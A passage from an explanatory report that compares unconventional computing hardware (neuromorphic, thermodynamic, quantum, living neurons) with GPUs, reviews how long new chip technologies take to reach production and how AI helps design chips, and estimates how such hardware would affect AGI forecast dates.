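| Loihi 2, measured on 24 chips | 370 million | 41.5 | 405 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for portable devices | 400 million | 14.9 | 719 |
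| Nvidia H100, running the same model as Loihi 2 | 370 million | 13.4 | 10,100 |
| Taalas HC1 (company figures) | 8 billion | 17,000 | 12 |

Loihi 2 used a little over half as much energy as the small GPU. But it used seven times as much as estimated from one chip, partly because that estimate left out communication between chips. Abreu and colleagues expect tuning to close much of the gap.

The comparison with the H100 overstates Loihi 2's advantage, since one user running a tiny model leaves most of a large GPU idle. When the H100 processed a 16,000-token prompt, which gave it more to do at once, it used only 0.9 millijoules per token, against 3.7 for Loihi 2. Loihi 2 compares less well with the HC1, which runs a model over 20 times as large for about a thirtieth of the energy.

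The model was also weak. On six multiple-choice tests it averaged 39.6%, where guessing would score about 33%. A Transformer of the same size with similar training scored 41.1%, and Qwen2-500M, a slightly larger model with better training, scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues measured this accuracy on a GPU and checked that the chip's calculations closely matched the GPU's. The chips did not yet run the layers that convert between words and numbers.

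Each Loihi 2 chip held about 15 million parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 65,000 chips, or 56 Hala Points. *SpikeToken* (2026), which presents a way to split text into tokens using spikes, concludes that neuromorphic hardware is not ready for large language models.

Chips like Loihi 2 could run models more efficiently if more of the models' signals were zero, because the chips can skip zeros. Richter and colleagues trained a similar model to set small signals to zero, which removed up to 76% of its arithmetic with little loss of accuracy. They project that on Loihi 2 it would have up to 37 times less delay and use 16 times less energy than a Transformer on a small GPU. They did not measure this version on the chip, but combined measurements of the original model on Loihi 2 with a formula for the benefit of skipping zeros.

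Projections for models that use true spikes deserve more suspicion. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on such models and found no energy measurements on neuromorphic hardware. Most of the papers estimated energy by multiplying the number of additions by the energy of one addition. This leaves out the energy needed to read a weight from memory for each addition, which is about 26 times that of the addition itself. It also leaves out the energy needed to deliver the spikes and power idle circuits.

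Oh and Lee calculate that, on Loihi 2, three published models would use at least 10 to 26 times the energy reported for them. Oh and Lee's figures come from a simulator that underestimated one published Loihi 2 measurement by a factor of more than ten, so the real energy use could be even higher. Accuracy is also a problem. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) reports that its spiking model is clearly worse than an ordinary network at predicting text.

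Neuromorphic chips seem to work best on one small job at a time. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) describes a small model that ran on a fraction of a watt and matched a GPU's accuracy on a classification task. The chip used less energy than the GPU for single inputs, but the GPU tended to be more efficient when it could process many inputs at once, as an AI company's data centre does.

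### Circuits that compute with noise

A program that generates pictures chooses at random among possible pictures, favouring the likelier ones. Statisticians call this *sampling* from a probability distribution. An ordinary computer calculates the probabilities and then uses artificial random numbers to choose. A *probabilistic* or *thermodynamic* computer would get its randomness from the natural jiggling of electrons in its circuits.

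One design uses a grid of circuits that each flip at random between +1 and −1. A circuit's neighbours influence how often it takes each value. With the simplest settings,

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2S</sup>)

where S is the sum of the neighbours' values, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. Suppose a circuit has two neighbours, each with a connection strength of 0.5. If both neighbours are at +1, S is 1 and the circuit takes the value +1 about 88% of the time. If they disagree, S is 0 and the chance is 50%. If both are at −1, it is 12%.

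As every circuit keeps updating in this way, the grid moves through different patterns, some more often than others. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the common patterns resemble the training pictures. To get a new picture, the computer runs the grid for a while and then reads its values.

A well-trained grid gets stuck on one kind of picture. If the training pictures show dogs and aeroplanes, a grid that has settled on a dog can reach an aeroplane only by passing through many unlikely patterns. The better the grid fits the training pictures, the longer the change takes.

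The American startup Extropic has a way around this. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, use a chain of up to eight grids, each of which removes some of the noise from a picture, so no single grid has to do anything very hard. Their estimate of the energy for one picture is roughly

8 grids × 250 rounds × 4,900 circuits × 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules = 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> joules

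They calculate that this is about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU needs for pictures of similar quality. They measured only the circuit that produces random bits. They simulated the rest of the machine on a GPU and estimated its energy use from physical models. They also calculated the GPU's energy use rather than measuring it, and assumed that the GPU reaches its advertised efficiency, which favours the GPU.

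The task was tiny, using small black-and-white images of clothes, and the largest model had about 50,000 circuits. Jelinčič and colleagues acknowledge that reducing data to black and white doesn't work in general, and that this kind of grid can't grow indefinitely.

For small colour pictures, the system also included an ordinary neural network to translate between the picture and the grid. This network was about a tenth the size of an ordinary network that did equally well on its own. Because it still has to run on ordinary hardware, the energy use would fall by a factof about ten, not 10,000.

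Normal Computing, another American startup, has gone further in building a machine. Its first prototype had eight linked circuits on a board. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* explains that the circuits' natural noise was too faint to use, so the team added noise from a random-number generator, which used energy. The company then designed a digital chip, CN101. Tom's Hardware's *World's first thermodynamic computing chip reaches tape-out* reported in 2025 that the chip was supposed to be up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient on suitable tasks.

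A year later, in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (2026), Coles, the company's chief scientist, reported that one chip could generate handwritten digits and six chips together could generate small colour pictures. The chips took 62 times fewer cycles when they worked on all the layers at once than when they ran them in order. That comparison did not involve a GPU, and Coles gave no measured energy saving. He called the results small-scale. He also said that the company's systems for a different, in-memory design run models of up to 128 billion parameters, but gave no figures for their speed or energy use.

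The clearest measured gain comes from a task outside mainstream AI. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a machine with a million random bits, built from reprogrammable digital chips. On a problem of finding the best arrangement of many linked items, it was 17 to 25 times as fast as a GPU, which used 3.6 to 5.1 times as much energy. A smaller version used less than 2% of the GPU's energy. A chip designed for the purpose might do better, but the task is more like the puzzles that the optical chip PACE solves than like running a language model.

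Thermodynamic computing is decades behind digital neural networks on ordinary AI tasks. The Molecular Foundry (2026), a laboratory in California, reports that simulated thermodynamic neurons recognized 93% of handwritten digits in a standard test. Digital networks passed 99% on the same test in the 1990s. Stephen Whitelam, a physicist who worked on the simulated neurons, told Quanta Magazine that designs so far are only as capable as "the small digital neural networks of around 1990".

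### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For certain problems, an algorithm can use this to find the answer in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer needs. But each step is much slower, and so is getting data in and out.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared an existing GPU, Nvidia's A100, with a hypothetical quantum computer that might exist in a few decades. They assumed it had 10,000 fully error-corrected qubits and made other generous assumptions.

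| | A100 GPU | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Data in or out per second | 10,000 gigabits | 1 gigabit |
| 16-bit multiplications per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 |

At one gigabit a second, loading a trillion 4-bit parameters would take over an hour, compared with 0.4 seconds for the GPU. Some quantum algorithms solve certain systems of equations exponentially faster than any known ordinary method, but they lose this advantage if the machine has to load the equations from ordinary memory. Training a language model requires loading trillions of words, so these algorithms are poorly suited to it.

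Many proposed uses in machine learning offer only a *quadratic* speed-up, in which a quantum computer takes X steps where an ordinary one takes X<sup>2</sup>. The quantum computer wins only if X is larger than the ratio of the two machines' speeds. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that an ordinary chip designed for the task could do 550 trillion multiplications a second, so

X = (550 × 10<sup>12</sup>) / 10,500 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>

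Even if each step is a single multiplication, the quantum computer is faster than the ordinary chip only on problems that take it about two months or more. If each step takes 1,000 multiplications, that threshold rises to 160 years. Hoefler and colleagues therefore list many approaches to training AI among the uses unlikely to benefit from quantum computers, at least with current quantum algorithms. They expect more from chemistry, materials science and codebreaking, where the speed-up can be exponential and there is little data to load.

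Newer work supports this argument's point about speed. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) considers it unlikely that current quantum technology will ever perform basic operations faster than ordinary computers, so any advantage must come from needing fewer of them. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) notes that some recent demonstrations used only a few thousand operations, and estimates that broad practical use will take between 10<sup>9</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations. A Rubin GPU does 10<sup>12</sup> 4-bit operations in about 30 microseconds, so each quantum operation would have to replace an enormous number of ordinary ones to be worthwhile.

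*The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) proves that ordinary computers can't predict some of the advantages that quantum computers will have. A useful quantum method for learning could therefore come as a surprise. This is a reason to give that possibility some probability, but forecasters can't use it to calculate a date.

### Living neurons

Some researchers use real neurons instead of imitating them. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment. The team grew neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong, in a system they called DishBrain. Each culture had about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a commentary on the ethics of the work. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons.

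Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons through the location and rate of their pulses. The software moved the paddle up or down based on activity in other parts of the culture. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave a brief, regular pulse. When it missed, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. Kagan and colleagues were testing a theory that neurons change their activity to make their input more predictable.

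The researchers ran 399 sessions. In 239, living neurons played with full information about the game. The others were controls in which the dish had no cells, the neurons got no information about the game, or random numbers moved the paddle. The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the last 15. Rallies grew longer only in the cultures that received information about the game. The human neurons began worse than the controls and ended slightly better than the mouse neurons.

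This is evidence that a flat layer of neurons can adapt to feedback within minutes, but much weaker evidence of intelligence. Other neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience". Kagan and colleagues define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, but most readers would take it to mean far more.

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, began selling a self-contained successor called the CL1 in 2025. Other groups work with organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of brain cells, which can hold more connections than a flat layer. Neither the CL1 nor any organoid has done anything close to what language models do.

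Kagan and colleagues suggest that general biological intelligence might arrive before the artificial kind, because biology is efficient. Neurons may need less practice than software to learn a task, and *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain with reinforcement learning programs on this point. But a program can play thousands of games at once, while each culture plays one game in real time. An AI company can also train a model once and run 100,000 copies, whereas nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another. Cultures survive for only months, so people would have to train each replacement from the start.

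### What the brain's 20 watts imply

The best argument for machines that compute in a different way is that the human brain already does so on about 20 watts, less than a hundredth of what a data centre needs for each Rubin GPU. Human-level intelligence is therefore possible with very little power, and today's chips and algorithms may be far from the best way to achieve it.

How the brain's energy efficiency compares with that of chips depends on how much computing the brain does. If Carlsmith's best guess of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is right, the brain does 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. That is only about 3.6 times Rubin's figure for 4-bit arithmetic, and ordinary chips would close the gap in about four years at their recent pace. Carlsmith's range is wide, though. At the low end, the brain would be 28 times less efficient than Rubin, and at the high end it would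 be 360 times more efficient.

The brain compares much better with GPUs on memory. By Moravec's estimate, its synapses store about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would fill the memory of nearly 350 Rubin GPUs. With their cooling and networking, those GPUs draw almost 900 kilowatts, over 40,000 times as much as a brain. But if they stay fully busy, they could run about 12,000 copies of the same mind at once, so each copy would use about 70 watts.

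Hardware that keeps memory and calculation together, as the brain does, would therefore help most in a machine that runs a single mind, such as a robot. It would help much less in data centres, where AI companies do most of their work and thousands of copies of a model share the same weights.

The brain has a larger advantage in learning. In 30 years it uses about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at Rubin's maximum 16-bit efficiency would use about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, or 31,000 times as much. By Carlsmith's best guess, the brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time, so the gap comes mostly from the training run performing 1,000 times as many operations, and less from each operation taking 31 times as much energy.

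So most of this gap comes from how much the brain learns per operation. If that reflects a better learning method, and not just a head start from evolution, researchers might find the method and run it on GPUs. But if it works only on hardware like the brain's, new machines would be essential. Nobody knows which is true, and the answer matters more than the fact that the brain runs on 20 watts.

A new kind of machine has to compete with software that people have been improving for years. Jelinčič and colleagues blame the hardware lottery for the lack of algorithms suited to other machines, but that explanation doesn't make such algorithms easier to find.

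Suppose a device uses 10,000 times less energy per operation than a GPU, but the only methods that run on it are as inefficient as those of 2012. Given the 3,360-fold gain from better algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the device would have only a threefold energy advantage over a GPU running 2023 methods. If methods for GPUs kept improving threefold a year and the device's methods didn't improve, that advantage would be gone in a year. The device's developers might catch up faster, since the first improvements are often the easiest and AI can now write much of the code. But human-level AI is already closer if AI can do more of this work.

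Some of the companies seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Coles criticizes random-bit machines because their users have to train new models, and says that Normal Computing builds for the models people already run. Sparxity, called SpiNNcloud until October 2026, now sells its brain-inspired chip as a way to skip unnecessary work in AI models.

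## How long does new hardware take to reach AI companies?

A new AI chip made with an existing manufacturing process can reach mass production about three years after its engineers start work. A new process takes far longer. Two of the most successful recent advances in chipmaking, the FinFET transistor and extreme ultraviolet lithography, took 13 and 33 years to get from the laboratory into mass production. Where a new device falls between these extremes depends mostly on how much of today's factories it can use.

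### Two inventions that took decades

A transistor uses the voltage on its gate to switch the current through a channel on or off. In the flat transistors of the 1990s, the gate touched only the top of the channel, and as engineers made channels shorter, more current leaked through when the transistor was off. A FinFET raises the channel into a thin fin and wraps the gate around three sides of it, which greatly reduces the leakage.

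Hitachi made an early version of the FinFET transistor in December 1989, and a team at the University of California, Berkeley, made a much smaller one in December 1998, according to the *List of semiconductor scale examples*. *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011) traces Intel's design to the Berkeley project, which began in 1997. Intel announced its transistor in May 2011 and planned to have its first high-volume chip ready for production by the end of that year (EEJournal, 2011). TSMC and Samsung, which make chips for other companies, followed between 2014 and 2016, according to SemiWiki's *FinFET Wiki*. Companies without their own factories, such as Nvidia, therefore waited about 16 years after the Berkeley demonstration to use the transistor.

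Chipmakers were slow to adopt FinFETs partly because of the technical difficulty, but also because they had little reason to switch while they could keep improving flat transistors. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* describes how they kept shrinking flat transistors by stretching the silicon and changing the gate materials. Even when Intel switched to FinFETs, TSMC stayed with flat transistors for one more generation. A new AI device will face the same kind of competition for as long as ordinary chips keep improving.

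Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuits on silicon using very short-wavelength light, which can draw finer lines. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT first demonstrated it in 1986, with details 4 micrometres across. By 1990, researchers at AT&T had printed patterns of 50 nanometres, 80 times finer (*EUV Lithography*). Mass production began 29 years later, in 2019.

Engineers spent much of that time developing the light source. A dim source exposes each wafer slowly, so a factory can't print enough chips to pay for the machine. In the early 2000s the most promising source used an electrical discharge, but engineers later found they could get more power by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* reports that the American company Cymer was promoting an unstable 30-watt source in 2007. It says Cymer first showed how to reach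 250 watts, the level factories needed, in 2014. Chipmakers began volume production in 2019.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, calls the development of EUV lithography *A 20-year dream*, while *EUV Lithography* puts the total at 35 years. By either count, the laboratory result that looked most like success came near the beginning.

### A new chip from an existing factory

Work on a new chip goes much faster when the manufacturing process already exists, as it did for OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. Most of the dates here come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). OpenAI began hiring a team in mid-2024 and sent the finished design to the factory, a step called *tape-out*, about 16 months later, in November 2025. OpenAI gives a figure of nine months, counted from the initial design. *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital,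 puts the usual design time at 18 to 36 months for the most advanced processes and 12 to 24 months for older ones.

By late August 2026 the team had been testing chips for three months, so fabrication and packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, must have taken about six months. Nvidia completed the equivalent tape-out for Rubin in October 2025 and was starting to ship systems to customers ten months later.

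OpenAI plans to start installing the Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output to come in late 2027. A revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory in August.

| Step | Time | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a laboratory device into a manufacturing process | 13 years | FinFET, from Berkeley's demonstration to Intel's production |
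| The same | 33 years | EUV, from NTT's first demonstration |
| Design the chip | 16 months | Jalapeño, from the first hires |
| Make and package the first chips | About 6 months | Jalapeño |
| Get AI models outside the original plan running well | Up to 2 months | Jalapeño, three models |
| Go from first chips to the bulk of production and installation | About 18 months | Jalapeño, planned, including the software work |

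The steps after the first take about 40 months in total, counting the software work only once. Jalapeño, which uses the same generation of high-bandwidth memory as Rubin, could skip the first step because TSMC already had the process. A new substrate has to go through that step, and the later ones will probably take longer too, because its developers also need design tools, testing equipment and a reliable way to connect the device to ordinary memory. If it needs its own factory, construction adds roughly two years, based on figures in Epoch AI's GATE model.

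Some unusual devices can skip part of this process. Loihi 2 is an ordinary silicon chip with an unusual design, and the analog chip from IBM and Micron uses flash memory, which Micron already mass-produces. Drexler's molecular computer is the furthest from production, because nobody has built even a laboratory version.

Once a new chip accounts for most new orders, it soon provides most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI found that this capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, older machines would provide at most 1/2.6, or 38%, of the total a year later. A chip that accounted for every new order would therefore provide 62%, and one that accounted for half of them would provide about 31%.

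Installing new hardware can take longer where electricity is scarce. According to Shan and colleagues, new grid connections often take longer than the chips or the buildings, so some companies install gas turbines on site. The shortage delays new data centres, but it also gives companies a strong reason to buy efficient chips. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip for performance per watt because power currently limits the company more than money does.

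### Nvidia's software advantage

A chip also needs software, and most AI developers have written theirs for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming them, in 2007. Since then programmers have written many *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, as fast as a particular chip allows. A rival chip may have the same theoretical speed but run a model slowly until somebody writes new kernels for it.

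Training needs more of this software than inference does. The kernels must also calculate how to adjust the parameters, and thousands of chips have to exchange results for months without small errors building up. A mistake can waste an expensive training run, so a company needs a good reason to be the first to train on a new chip.

Google managed the change to TPUs by designing the chips, writing the programming tools for them, and making its own researchers the first users, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to take the risk. It began its first TPU project in 2013, announced a version that could train networks in 2017, and used TPUs to train the language model BERT in 2018. It has since trained its Gemini models on them.

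Amazon needed a partner for its Trainium chip, which it announced in 2020. Anthropic did not name Amazon its main training partner until 2024, when it also said that its engineers were writing low-level code for the chip. By then Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic.

It took AMD several generations of chips to get into OpenAI's data centres. The two companies worked together on hardware and software for the MI300X and MI350X, and agreed to begin large-scale deployment with the next series, the MI450 (I-Connect007). As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, which is a lot to pay for a customer. The agreement to deploy the chips doesn't show that OpenAI will train its best models on them.

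AI may be weakening Nvidia's software advantage. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that engineers using the company's coding agent took no more than two months to get three models from outside the original plan running well. For selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, saw speed more than double in certain settings in under two weeks, and they think the advantage of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, is "potentially dead".

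Jalapeño alone doesn't justify that conclusion. All these results are for inference, and OpenAI supplied most of the numbers. The test gives the model one prompt at a time, which is easier to tune for than the long exchanges of an AI agent. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers because the chip isn't designed for training. Shan and colleagues also mention that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer without success.

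Jalapeño also performs the same matrix multiplications as a GPU, so the coding agent only had to find a fast way to do them. Rewriting kernels wouldn't be enough for circuits that compute with noise or spikes, which often need a different kind of network.

### What AI can do for chip design

The best-known attempt to automate chip design is AlphaChip, a Google program that places the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. It places them one at a time and is trained by reinforcement learning, scoring higher for layouts with short, uncrowded wires. TechCrunch's *How Ricursive Intelligence raised $335M at a $4B valuation in 4 months* reports that AlphaChip takes hours to produce a layout that would normally take human designers a year, and that Google has used it for three generations of TPU.

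Other researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that a commercial tool and an older search technique often produced better layouts than a rebuilt version of the method. AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test had used far less computing power and had skipped the stage in which the program practises on other chips. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Google's own designs, which are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for production, but it doesn't show whether a commercial tool would have done worse.

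Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works on code, including the code that describes circuits. A language model proposes changes, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimized heavily, and Google put the simpler circuit into a forthcoming TPU. It also sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Google could use the faster kernel immediately, but it could not benefit from the simpler circuit until the next chip was ready.

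By late 2026, AI was making similar improvements across larger parts of a chip. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had shrunk Jalapeño's matrix units by 10% and another group of arithmetic units by 8%. In work with AMD, OpenAI's models improved a combined measure of power, speed and area by up to 14% in designs for AMD's main GPUs, and AMD put some of the changes into designs it sent for manufacture, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026). Making a whole chip 14% better value would equal about four months of ordinary progress.

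The time AI saves is harder to estimate. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, says AI has cut design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year, and gives Jalapeño as a leading example. But in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, Shilov (2026) cautions that nobody outside the project knows how much of the project's speed came from AI. Shan and colleagues believe AI helped, but they also credit heavy spending, practical design choices and a very good team.

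The creators of AlphaChip founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to shorten chip design from years to weeks, and raised $335 million within months. The company's main public result so far is the language model described in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. It trained the model for $32 million and uses a variant in its chip-design platform. The model scores 80.5% on a test of agentic coding, which is strong for its size, but the announcement doesn't include a chip or any measurement of design time. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that, according to critics, self-improving AI has so far worked only on narrow tasks.

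Architect Labs, another startup, has shown a more complete design. Two people wrote the specification for an accelerator called Redwood, and the company says its AI then designed and checked the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs small language models on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other chips. From the FPGA version, the company projects that a manufactured Redwood chip would have 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia GPU (华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*).

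In November 2026, the company went further with a general-purpose processor whose basic design also came from AI. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) reports that it has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core on 25 test programs, 15 of which the AI did not see during development. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) notes that people chose the programs. The work ended with a final layout, without a manufactured chip.

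Even if such tools work as well as their makers hope, design is only part of the schedule. If AI had cut Jalapeño's 16 months of design to one, the whole project would have taken 25 months instead of 40. For a device that also needed 13 years to become manufacturable, as the FinFET did, cutting the same 15 months would shorten the total by only 8%.

AI could save more time if it helped to develop the process itself. With good simulations, engineers in the early 2000s might have known to give up on electrical discharges and concentrate on tin droplets. But they would still have had to build the light source and run it long enough to find out what broke. If a process needs ten rounds of test chips, each taking six months to make, those rounds take five years however quickly AI analyses the results. Running several versions in each round would reduce the number of rounds but not the length of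 each one.

### Three feedback loops

Better AI can help people make better chips, or more of them, and those chips can then run better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI improves. It separates improvements to chips from the more familiar idea of AI improving its own software.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain can help AI research | Likely delay |
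|---|---|---|
| Software | Researchers test the new method and train or update a model | Days to months |
| Chip technology | A factory makes the new chips, and a company installs them | One to several years |
| Chip production | People or robots build more factories and equipment | Several years at first |

The ranking by speed is Forethought's, while the delays are rough figures based on the cases above. Jalapeño is an early example of the second loop. OpenAI's models helped design it while running mostly on other companies' chips. Most of the new chips will arrive about two years after the tape-out, and they will run models several generations newer than the ones that helped design them.

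The software loop could therefore repeat many times in the time the chip-technology loop takes to run once. But the slower loops matter if software progress slows. Forethought argues that even if AI progress can't keep accelerating through software alone, it might if AI also improves chip technology, and then chip production. The slower loops also require far more companies to take part. One AI company could automate its own software research, but it can't speed up chip production without factories, equipment makers, mines and power stations.

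### A device shown in 2026

Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a device in 2026 with 100 times the price-performance of today's chips, and the device reaches most new AI installations at the start of 2034. This schedule is optimistic for a new substrate, because design, production and installation take about 40 months, which leaves less than five years to develop a manufacturing process.

If ordinary chips improve 1.5-fold a year, they will be 26 times better value by 2034 than they are today. The device will then have only about a fourfold advantage over them, unless its developers have kept improving it. Here is its effect on three of the dates that forecasters gave in 2026, calculated with the earlier formula for the time a leap saves.

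| Milestone | Date without the device | Effect of the device |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | None |
| AGI (Metaculus median) | 2033 | Almost none |
| AGI (median of the expert panel) | 2050 | 7 to 18 months earlier |

The device arrives years too late to affect the first date. A company might get early samples before the second date and use them for experiments, but they would be a small part of its computing power. The device would bring the third date forward by seven months if effective compute is growing tenfold a year in 2034, or by 18 months if growth has slowed to 2.5-fold. If the developers somehow kept the device 100 times better than its rivals, it would bring the third date forward by five years at the slower growth rate.

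A longer delay could remove even that benefit. If the device took 16 years to reach chip designers, as the FinFET did, it would arrive in 2042. If ordinary chips kept improving at their usual pace, they would by then be over 600 times better value than today's. Even if they stopped improving in 2038, around the central estimate for when they reach their physical limit, they would be about 130 times better value, and the device would have no advantage. If the device took as long as EUV did, it would arrive in 2059, after all three dates.

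AI companies may well be more impatient than the chipmakers who waited for FinFETs, because they are short of electricity and spend far more on computing than anyone did in the 1990s. More money could pay for developing several approaches at once and for building factories before the manufacturing process is finished, but it would do less to speed up each batch of test chips.

AI could also speed up work on the device. Suppose AI can do most research by the start of 2028 and halves the remaining six years of work. The device would then arrive in 2031, early enough to help if human-level AI in general would otherwise come in 2033. But the same AI would also be improving ordinary chips and AI software, probably faster, because it could test software within days. Human-level AI might therefore still arrive before the device, which would then affect only how far and how fast AI went beyond human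 level.
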